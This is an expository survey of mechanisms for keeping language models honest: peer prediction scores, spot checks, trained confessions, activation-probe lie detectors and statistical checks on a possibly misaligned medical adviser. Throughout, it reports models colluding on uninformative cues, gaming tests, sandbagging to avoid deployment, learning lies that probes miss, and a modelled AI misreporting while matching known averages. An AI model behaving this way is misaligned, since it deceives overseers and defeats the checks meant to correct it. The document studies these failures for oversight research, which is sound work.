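*Peer Elicitation Games* compare reports over many tasks, so they don't need anyone's expectations. In the version described in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and several others, the discriminators, mark each answer right or wrong. For every pair of discriminators, the overseer divides the tasks into two groups and makes a two-by-two table for each group, counting how often the pair gave each combination of marks. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants.

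Suppose a share π of the answers are right, and the two discriminators' marks are independent once the truth is fixed. The determinant of their joint table of probabilities is then

π(1 − π) × *J*₁ × *J*₂,

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the two discriminators' values of *J*. If half the answers are right and both discriminators pass 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, this is 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1225.

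If a discriminator passes every answer, one row of the table is empty, and if it marks answers at random, the two rows are proportional. In both cases the table's determinant is zero, so the expected reward is zero. The same happens when all the answers are right, because there are no wrong answers to tell apart from them.

Lying part of the time also lowers the payment. A discriminator that reverses a tenth of its marks multiplies its *J* by 0.8. Both determinants shrink by that factor, so the expected payment falls to 64% of what it was. But a discriminator that reverses *every* mark only changes the sign of both determinants, so their product stays the same and it earns as much as an honest one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tie, and assume that each model starts close to honest behaviour and that training keeps it there.

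They call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other discriminators do. But it is sometimes only tied for best. If all the others pass everything, every strategy, including honesty, earns zero on average.

In the experiments, three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each updated their marks over ten rounds, and a majority vote then chose the answers. Accuracy on MMLU was 70.7%, against 60.0% for the best alternative method, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, it was 87.0% against 78.0%. The weakest discriminator's accuracy on MMLU rose from 42.4% to 69.0%, and all three ended within a percentage point of each other. The experiments show that these models can pool what they know, but because the models had nothing to gain by lying, they don't show that the rewards would deter a model with a reason to mislead.

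The determinant belongs to a larger family of scores. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposed rewarding each agent according to the mutual information between its report and a peer's. Any measure of mutual information can be used if it falls when someone tampers with a report.

Mutual-information scores seem harder to fool than model judges. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested a version based on total variation distance on text that the experimenters had altered to mislead. The score ranked a faithful answer above a problematic one more than 70% of the time, compared with 54–67% for model judges. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that model judges matched human ratings better than other standard metrics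 but failed when the text was manipulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge had 20 failures across seven settings, while two of the mutual-information scores had none. In both papers, though, the experimenters did the manipulating, and models in training could learn to coordinate with each other.

### Knowledge that only one model has

If one model finds a bug that none of its peers can detect, they will call the code safe whether or not the bug is there, so an overseer can't use their reports to check whether the first model is telling the truth. The first model may even score higher by lying. If "faulty" is scored as a forecast that the peers will probably say "faulty" too, a model that predicts they will say "safe" does better by saying "safe" itself. This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, because the strongest model is the most likely to have information that no other model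 has.

A detailed answer can sometimes overcome this problem. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in slides on their method with a puzzle from a 1982 American college admissions test, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but most people say three, as the test's writers did. Someone who understands why the answer is four can also predict the common mistake, so a full explanation may help an expert guess what the others will say. But there may be no common mistake to predict, as with the undetected bug.

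The slides suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but describe both suggestions as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

Even when peers know the same things, their mistakes hide part of what each knows. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, considers a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently, a model's answer carries 0.37 nats of information about the truth but only 0.22 about another model's answer.

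Robertson's alternative is to run the same model repeatedly. The overseer asks it the same question twice, and it loses a point if the answers differ. If they match, she asks it new questions until it gives that same answer again, and it gets as many points as there were new questions, minus one. A model that says "yes" to everything repeats its answer on the first new question and gets no points. On average, the score measures how much the answer reveals about the question.

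This removes the need for peers, but consistent lying is still a problem because a model that reverses all its answers gets the same reward as an honest one. Robertson proves that honesty is an equilibrium when a model can misreport only by altering an answer it has already formed. But a model might instead base its answer on something irrelevant, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If half of all questions do, its answers would match every time, and it would get a higher reward than an honest model that is sometimes wrong.

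### Agreeing on something other than the truth

The same trick works between peers. Suppose two discriminators pass an answer only if it is long, whether or not it is right. They always agree, so if half the answers are long, their joint table has 0.5 in two opposite corners and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 0.25, compared with 0.1225 for the honest pair above. The reward depends on the square of the determinant, so judging by length earns about four times as much as judging honestly.

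The formula with *J*₁ and *J*₂ doesn't apply here because the two discriminators' marks are no longer independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues consider independence natural because the models process each answer separately. But separate models can notice the same features, and different language models share many of their mistakes.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is general. In their example, students grade each other's essays. Each student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes none. For every scheme that uses only the students' reports and works without knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, there are situations in which all the students would be better off if they all graded at a glance.

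The proof supposes that the low-effort cue has the same statistical pattern across students as careful judgements do. The scheme then cannot distinguish the two kinds of report, so it rewards both equally, and students who report the cue do less work. The theorem does not cover schemes like Miller and colleagues', in which the designer knows the distribution, but these still have equilibria in which the reports are uninformative.

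A shared cue can come from outside the question. Paid data labelers increasingly use language models to do their work, and two who consult the same model will agree whether or not it is right. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether peer prediction can still be used to assess such data.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether agents settle on bad equilibria. Gao and colleagues cite several in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. Qiu and colleagues tested language models, varying the number of deceivers among four models. With a 7B expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when there was one deceiver, but lower when there were two or three. With a 360M expert, honest models still scored higher against two deceivers,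 and the results were mixed against three. In further tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, small experts again did better than large ones, so the method doesn't work only by rewarding similarity to an honest majority.

### Peer scores or spot checks?

An overseer who can verify some of the reports can instead reward models for agreeing with the truth on the reports she checks and give a fixed reward for the rest. Gao and colleagues show that this can require fewer checks than using peer scores for the unchecked reports.

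Suppose half of all programs are safe. A model that examines a program carefully judges it correctly 90% of the time, at a cost of 0.04 points in effort. It could instead go by the program's length, which costs nothing and is unrelated to safety. The reward is 1 for agreement minus 0.5, the rate at which unrelated reports would agree. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Models' strategy | Average reward if checked | Average peer reward if unchecked |
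|---|---|---|
| All examine the code | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| All go by length | 0 | 0.5 |

If the overseer spot-checks a share *p* of reports and gives a flat reward for the rest, a model gains 0.4 × *p* by being careful. This makes up for the effort if she checks at least 10% of reports. If she uses peer scores for the unchecked reports instead, the models score 0.18 more on those reports by all going by length than by all being careful. She then has to check 38% of reports before the models do better overall by being careful.

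Larger rewards widen the gap. If she multiplies every reward by ten, spot checks alone need a rate of only 1%, but the combined scheme still needs 32%, because the extra reward for agreeing on length grows too.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under one condition, spot checks alone never need a higher rate than the combined scheme. The condition is that if careful work took no effort and nobody checked, the models would do at least as well by agreeing on the cue as by reporting honestly. Every scheme the researchers examined meets this condition under natural assumptions. Spot checks also make careful work the best choice for each model, whatever the others do.

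The comparison depends on what the overseer requires. Gao and colleagues require that the honest equilibrium give every agent at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium. If she only needs honesty to be *an* equilibrium, peer scores work in this example without any checks, since a model whose peers are careful gets 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28 by being careful and nothing by going by length. That might be enough if training starts from honest models and keeps them close to where they began, as Chen and colleagues assume. It would be risky if training had time to find another equilibrium with a higher payoff.

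Researchers have also disagreed about how to compare the two methods. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that had led to contradictory conclusions. It shows that two of them are the same in certain contexts, explains why the third differs, and proposes a common measure that expresses a peer scheme's effectiveness in terms of spot-checking.

Some designs combine peer scoring with checks. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teachers check only the top layer, and each lower layer earns its reward by comparison with the one above. If the checks are enough to keep the top layer honest, the second layer does best by being honest too, and the same holds for each layer below, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The students must know which layer they are in. An overseer could arrange models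 the same way, but she would still need some questions she can check, and the top-layer models would have to expect her to check them.

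## Confessions and lie detectors

If a model knows about a bug that its peers can't detect, its peers' reports won't show whether it is lying. The overseer can instead ask the model to describe its own conduct, or examine the internal activity behind its answer.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how to train models to give such accounts. After the model answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a *confession*, a second text in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. Another model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score is used only to train the confession, and the answer is rewarded separately.

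Suppose a model can't write the function a user wants, so it writes code that passes the tests without doing the job, and earns one point. If a single reward covered both the code and the confession, the model could lose that point by admitting the trick. With separate rewards, it keeps the point whatever it confesses, so it no longer gains anything on the code by hiding the trick. Even a small reward for the confession then makes honesty the better choice, as long as honest confessions score higher on average than dishonest ones.

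Separate rewards also prevent the model from gaining reward by misbehaving in some obvious way and then confessing. But the model may still have reasons to hide misbehavior that don't come from the training reward. For example, it may want to keep using a trick and expect developers to fix the tests once they learn of it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried to provoke it into cheating, hallucinating, scheming and breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

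Nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions. That is encouraging, but it also makes the tests weak evidence about whether a model with a reason to hide something would confess.

### What can the confession judge see?

The judge has no answer key, so it can only compare the confession with the evidence in the transcript. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is still "the path of least resistance". In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it does better by cheating. Even if it could also fool the confession judge half the time, it would do better to confess as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions.

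They expect the judge to do so because a model that cheated on purpose can show how, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. A confession therefore works like a critic's objection in a debate, except that the model points out its own fault.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. But the confessions became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so some of the improvement may have had another cause.

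In this case the evidence was in the text, and anyone who knew which sentence to check could count the words. The table shows how a judge might respond when the evidence is harder to find. (The figures are illustrative.)

| What the model did | Judge accepts an admission | Judge accepts a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated openly | 95% | 50% |
| Cheated subtly | 95% | 99% |
| Cheated without leaving a trace | 5% | 99% |
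| Did not cheat | 5% | 99% |

If every accepted confession earns one point, whether it admits or denies cheating, a model that cheated openly scores better by admitting it. A model that cheated subtly scores slightly better by denying it, because the judge mistakenly rejects 5% of honest admissions but rejects only 1% of false denials. The overseer can correct this by making an accepted admission worth at least 1.05 points.

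She can't do the same for cheating that leaves no trace. She would have to reward an accepted admission with more than 19.8 points, and then a model that had done nothing wrong would confess too. The last two rows are identical, so no reward based on this judge can distinguish them.

The judge can also check whether an answer is wrong more easily than it can check why the model gave it. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, the trained model was generally more likely to name the instruction it had broken, and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. There the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to stay below the limit.

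The main objection to confessions is that a very capable model's most dangerous misconduct may belong in the lower rows of the table. A model that confesses only to what the judge would have found anyway can score at least as well as an honest one. But to do this, the model has to predict what the judge will miss. In the second row, admitting the trick is the better choice if the model estimates that the judge has more than a 5% chance of noticing it.

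The overseer could also plant opportunities to cheat that she knows how to detect, so that she can check the model's reports on those tasks. If 2% of the cheating that would otherwise leave no trace happens in planted cases, the reward in those cases has to be about 46 times as large as elsewhere. As with random audits, the model must not be able to tell which cases she can check. Barak and colleagues prefer to train confessions across all of a developer's ordinary training tasks, partly so that models don't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

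They also compared confessions with the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In many tests, a monitor reading the confession did worse than one reading the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning. But a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

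### Confessions from models with implanted secrets

Researchers can test confessions by training secrets into models. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models achieved an F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines the share of hidden objectives uncovered with the share of detections that were correct. Without the training to admit mistakes, the model lied under the same questioning and scored zero. The trained models revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives.

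Other results depend more on what the model is hiding and how it is asked. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly among 14 models with different implanted quirks, and with the wording of the prompt. A control model with none of these quirks made up a specific, alarming confession, largely shaped by the question. An overseer who rewards admissions without checking their details would encourage more false confessions.

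Training a model to confess might also change how it behaves when it isn't confessing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter can't affect that answer. OpenAI and Li et al. instead train the weights the model normally uses.

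### Reading a model's activations

A confession still depends on what the model chooses to report. A lie detector may bypass that choice by reading the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The usual detector is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from known lies and honest statements.

Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of both safe and faulty code, so her verdict alone is useless. The overseer adds a detector that flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest statements. If its errors are independent of the reviewer's, the check table for a model that reports "safe" is now:

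| Knowledge state | Pass, no flag | Pass, flag | Fail, no flag | Fail, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code is safe | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Code is faulty | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The separation rises from zero to the detector's *J*, 0.75. To offset a one-point temptation, the overseer can deduct 1.33 points for each flagged report of "safe" and refund honest models' average loss. The detector could help even with a bug that no reviewer or peer would notice, because it picks up signs of lying rather than the bug itself.

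Unlike the reviewer, the detector responds to what the model reports as well as what it knows. A model that admits its code is faulty isn't lying, so the detector should rarely flag it. How often the detector flags a lying model also depends on which lies the model tells, and training can change those lies.

### Training on a lie detector's output

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful response scored 1 point, a lie that the probe detected scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. Missed lies scored highest to represent a hurried human labeller who prefers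 a convincing lie unless the detector flags it and prompts a closer look.

They then trained small Llama models on these preferences with two methods, GRPO and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). In GRPO, a reward model scores the model's responses. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of responses and writes none of its own during training. The table shows three of the trained models.

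| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught in the original data | Share of the trained model's responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the probe catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*, which is less than the one point for telling the truth whenever *d* is above one-third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29, far less than the truth, so the models should have learned to be honest. Yet models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their responses once the detection rate fell below about 75%.

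The formula fails because it uses the detection rate for the lies in the original data. Training can shift the model towards lies that go undetected, as it can with a judge's verdicts. If a probe always catches the same three-quarters of lies, the rest earn 2 points each, and once the model tells only those, the detection rate falls from 75% to zero.

This also helps explain why the two training methods differed. A model trained with GRPO tries many responses and learns which ones score well. A model trained with DPO sees one pair of responses per question, which makes it hard to learn which lies escape the probe. The DPO models gradually lied more as the detection rate fell, but their lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

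When the probe catches nearly every lie, the reward model's training data may contain too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples, so a detection rate high enough for a small model might be too low for a large one. But probes also tend to be more accurate on larger models. In their experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size had no clear effect.

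The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one produced a model that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detection rates above 90%, training methods with little exploration, and a strong penalty for drift, though they note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

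They also recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check for evasion. In the model that lied 93% of the time, almost all responses scored below the probe's threshold, but many scored well above honest ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

### Keeping the detector fixed

Training on a probe's output can also change the activations the probe reads. A model might keep lying in the same words while the internal pattern the probe detects disappears. To prevent this, the overseer can feed the trained model's text into a frozen copy of the original model and run the probe on that copy.

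Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes found doubtful factual claims in the model's text. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes, running on the frozen copy, scored its retractions and corrections. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using a strong language model with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

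The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model hallucinating less without inserted corrections. Another 35 came from the model hallucinating less in the text that followed an inserted correction, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

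The reward probes also kept their accuracy. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempts, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. They conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model in this case than evading the probes, but say further training might change this.

Freezing the original model can't be the whole explanation, because many of Cundy and Gleave's models became evasive even though the probe labelled responses that existed before training and so never read the trained model's activations. Cundy and Gleave also gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, while Prasad and colleagues gave no extra reward for a false claim. A probe may therefore be much safer as a reward when the model has little else to gain by fooling it.

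### Lies the detector has not seen before

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a model on its output. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that many earlier tests used models that may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or repeat it without any belief either way.

They therefore trained 13 models that would deny a belief shown in their written reasoning. For example, one reasoned that its user was female and chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares how three detectors performed on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. *J* is calculated from balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements.

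| Detector | *J* for prompted lies | *J* for trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.70 | 0.00 |

An overseer who calibrated the first probe on prompted lies would think a penalty of about 1.4 points was enough to offset a one-point temptation, but she would need 25 points. Part of the probe's drop in performance came from the threshold, since the probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. A language model that read the chain of thought had a *J* of 0.64, but its task was easier because Cooney and colleagues had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They did not train any of the models against the detectors.

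Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to classify their own statements as lies or not. Training raised the chance that a detector scored a lie above an honest statement from 60% to 95% for the kinds of lie in the training data. For other kinds it reached only 70–75%, and more varied training data didn't help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar limit for probes. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user or because the user had asked for falsehoods.

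A model may sometimes give a wrong explanation without lying. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, a star next to an option led the model to choose it, but the model gave a different reason. They suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice. If so, the model is reporting its belief honestly, and neither a confession nor a lie detector would reveal the real cause.

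Detection can work better on dishonesty that researchers didn't implant. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the knowledge. When asked to classify their own answers, they identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

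One possible reason is that these models' developers trained them to avoid certain facts but not to deny doing so, whereas Cooney and colleagues' models had learned to deny their secrets. Casademunt and colleagues also tried to make the censored models answer truthfully in the first place. Several methods helped, including training on honest answers about unrelated topics, but none eliminated the false answers.

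## Medical predictions checked only against known averages

An overseer without a reliable lie detector may still know statistics that a truthful report has to match. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much protection such statistics give. The overseer in its model is a designer who decides which patients should have a risky treatment. She knows from past data that 40% of patients need it, and she asks an AI how a new patient attribute relates to that need. The AI knows the relationship, but the designer can check only whether its report agrees with the 40% average.

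### A false report with the right average

Suppose the attribute is a genetic marker that 40% of patients have. The designer gains a point for each treated patient who needs the treatment and loses a point for each treated patient who doesn't. Untreated patients don't affect her score. She therefore treats a group if the AI reports that at least half of it needs treatment.

The patients with the marker are exactly the ones who need treatment. A misaligned AI reports that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the other patients do.

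| Report | Need with marker | Need without marker | Implied average | Whom she treats | Actual payoff per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 0% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 40% | The 40% with the marker | 0.4 |
| False | 0% | 66.7% | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 40% | The 60% without it | −0.6 |

Without the AI, the designer would have treated nobody and scored zero. The false report makes her expect a gain of 0.6 × (⅔ − ⅓) = 0.2, but nobody she treats needs treatment. A smaller exaggeration would also work. If the AI said that 55% of patients without the marker and 17.5% of those with it needed treatment, the average would still be 40% and she would treat the same people.

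Rewards can't solve this if the average is the only check. Suppose the misaligned AI gains whatever the designer loses. Its temptation to give the false report is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If that report were true instead, the AI's temptation to give the other report would be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The average is 40% in both cases, so the two rows of the check table are identical. Because the temptations sum to 1.6, which is more than zero, no rewards based on this check can remove both.

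### What an average leaves open

Let *x*₁ be the rate of need among patients with the marker and *x*₂ the rate among the rest. The designer knows only that

0.4*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ = 0.4.

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the AI lowers *x*₁ by three percentage points and raises *x*₂ by two, the left side doesn't change. Repeating this step until *x*₁ reaches zero gives the false report.

With more groups, the unknown rates form a vector *x*, and the weights of each known average form a row of a matrix *A*. The overseer can check only *Ax*. A lie that changes the rates by *v* goes undetected if *Av* = 0, meaning that *v* is in the null space of *A*. The number of independent directions in which the AI can lie undetected is the number of unknown rates minus the number of independent averages. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide patients into as many as 1,024 groups, so a single average leaves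 1,023 such directions.

Statisticians call this the problem of *ecological inference*, or drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (Manski, 2018) gives the range of rates consistent with a known average. If a share *q* of patients have an attribute and the overall rate is *p*, the rate among those patients must lie between (*p* − (1 − *q*))/*q* and *p*/*q*, and between 0 and 1. For patients without the marker, this range runs from 0 to two-thirds, and the false report is exactly at the limit. For patients with the marker, it runs from 0 to 1, so the average doesn't rule out any rate.

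One of Manski's examples is a widely used tool that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from eight characteristics but doesn't ask about heavy drinking. A doctor who knows that a patient drinks heavily might adjust the prediction by intuition, but in the research he reviews, clinicians did no better than statistical predictions even when they had extra information. He suggests clinicians should instead set limits on how much the extra attribute could matter, which narrows the range of possible risks.

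Finer averages also limit how far the AI can mislead the designer. Suppose half the patients are women, of whom 60% have the marker, and half are men, of whom 20% do. If the marker still identifies exactly who needs treatment, the designer's records will show that 60% of women and 20% of men need it. The AI now has to match both averages. It can no longer persuade her to treat men without the marker, because at most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of them could need treatment. It can still persuade her to treat only the women without the marker, who make up 20% of all patients. The worst lie therefore leaves her worse off than treating nobody by 0.2 per patient, instead of 0.6.

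Whether a reporter wants to tell an invisible lie depends on its aims. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, describe a used-car seller whose cars are 30% good and 70% bad. She promises to pass all the good ones and enough bad ones that 60% of all her cars pass. Buyers can see how many cars pass, but not which, so she can fail every good car and pass a bad one in its place. She gains 1 from each swap, because she sells a bad car that is worth nothing to her for 2, and keeps a good car that is worth 1 to her and would have sold for 2.

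A school that grades its students has the opposite incentive from the car seller if it gains 2 from placing a strong student in a job and 1 from placing a weak one. It would lose a point each time it swapped a strong student's grade with a weak student's, so it keeps its promise even though nobody checks individual grades. Lin and Liu prove that a promise is credible exactly when no cycle of such swaps benefits the sender. This closely resembles the loop condition that Bergemann and colleagues take from Rochet. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI can tell the same undetectable lies, but the misaligned AI acts to hurt the designer, so it behaves like the car seller.

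### Trust, distrust and hedge points

Since the designer can't give the AI an incentive to be honest, Fudenberg and Liang have her limit the harm a lie can do by choosing which attributes the AI sees. They assume she can find an attribute shared by any proportion of patients she likes, though she doesn't know how it relates to their need for treatment. For each choice, they calculate a best case, in which the attribute is as useful as possible and the AI is honest, and a worst case, in which both the facts and the AI's behaviour are as unfavourable as possible.

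| Choice when 40% need treatment | Share the attribute picks out | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust point | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge point | Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Between hedge and trust | 25% | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| Trust point | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At the distrust point, the designer ignores the AI and treats nobody. At the trust point, she gives the AI an attribute that could identify everyone who needs treatment, as in the marker example.

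The hedge point is just under 20% because a larger attribute group would let the AI persuade the designer to treat everyone else. If the attribute picks out 19% of patients, the rate of need among the other 81% can't exceed 0.4/0.81 = 49%, so no report that fits the average will persuade her to treat them, and the AI can at most get her to treat the 19%. If the attribute picks out 25%, the AI can report a rate of 0.4/0.75 = 53% for the remaining three-quarters, and she will treat them all. In the worst case, this group includes everyone who doesn't need treatment. Going from the hedge point to 25% therefore adds 0.05 to her best case but takes 0.25 off her worst.

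The best choice depends on the weight α she gives the worst case. The trust point is worth 0.4 − α, the hedge point 0.2 − 0.4α and the distrust point zero, so she should choose trust if α is below one-third, hedge if it is between one-third and one-half, and distrust if it is above one-half.

Fudenberg and Liang offer the probability that the AI is misaligned as one interpretation of α, but this leaves out the best case's other assumption, that the attribute is useful. An honest AI would gain her nothing if the attribute were useless, so she may want to hedge even if she is fairly sure that the AI is honest.

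When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, she doesn't need a separate hedge point. Suppose 25% need it, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The AI can report any rate for the 1%, but the rate it reports for the rest has to be between 24.2% and 25.3%, so it can make her mistreat at most 1% of patients. An honest AI can also help at most 1%. Each additional percent of patients she lets the AI influence increases the possible harm and the possible benefit equally, up to the 25% who need treatment.

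### Limits on numbers, inputs and advice

In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the designer decide in advance how many patients to treat in each group, while the AI chooses which ones. If she sets the share at 40% in the marker example, the AI can't get her to treat all of the 60% without the marker, and the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. Possible harm and benefit still grow at the same rate, so a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight would still rather not use the AI.

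The designer can do better by limiting how informative the AI's inputs are. In one of the paper's examples, four-ninths of patients need treatment and she gives the worst case a weight of five-eighths. With unrestricted inputs, her best choice is to treat nobody. Suppose instead that she uses only inputs that cannot pick out a group in which fewer than one-third of patients need treatment, and that she treats one-sixth of patients. In the best case, all the treated patients need treatment and she gains 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them do and she loses 1/18. The weighted total is ⅜ × 1/6 − ⅝ × 1/18 = 1/36, a small gain.

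These limits should be lopsided. When most patients don't need treatment, the inputs can be as informative as possible about who needs it but should be less informative about who doesn't, because a misaligned AI would use information about who doesn't need treatment to choose whom to treat. But the designer must know these limits without knowing how the inputs relate to need, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how she could work them out from the data she shares.

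Another approach limits how far the AI's advice can move a decision. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers an adviser that is honest with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. The best cautious policy is to take moderate advice at face value and replace extreme advice with the nearest belief inside a "trust region". Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, the adviser knows the answer, and the decision-maker's loss is the squared error of her estimate. If the adviser is honest with probability 0.8, she should treat a report of "certainly yes" as an 80% chance of yes. If the probability of honesty is below one-half, she should ignore the advice.

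Dworczak and Smolin's decision-maker knows how often an honest adviser would give each report, but Fudenberg and Liang's designer doesn't know whether the attribute is informative. With more than two possible answers, advice can sometimes be worth having even if the adviser is probably misaligned.

### Sampling outcomes within each group

To expose the lie itself, the designer needs data that link each patient's attribute to the outcome. She could treat a few randomly chosen patients, record whether each has the marker, and see who benefits. The table shows the probabilities for one such patient under the true report and under the false one.

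| Which report is right | Marker, benefits | Marker, no benefit | No marker, benefits | No marker, no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| False report | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The separation is 0.8. If she forgot to record the marker, the separation would fall to zero, because the chance that a patient benefits is 0.4 in both rows. A larger sample without the marker would only give her a better estimate of the average she already knew.

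She can also sample each group separately. One patient with the marker is enough to distinguish the true report from the false one, since the true report implies that the patient will benefit and the false one implies that the patient won't. For patients without the marker, the separation is two-thirds with one patient and 0.96 with three. Measuring *x*₁ gives her a second equation, and the known average then determines *x*₂.

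With 1,024 groups, she can pick patients at random instead of measuring every rate, and score the AI's reported rate for each patient's group with the quadratic penalty. In the marker example, the true report has a penalty of zero and the false one has an average penalty of 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × (⅔)² = 0.67. Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 offsets the one point the AI could gain by reporting falsely, provided she scores a patient for every report. If she samples less often, she has to raise the penalty in proportion, as with random audits.

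Milder lies are harder to detect, but they also do less harm. To get a group treated, the AI has to report a rate of at least 50%. If the true rate is 45%, the designer loses 0.1 points per treated patient, and the reported rate may be only five percentage points too high. If the true rate is zero, she loses a full point per patient, but the reported rate has to be at least 50 percentage points too high.

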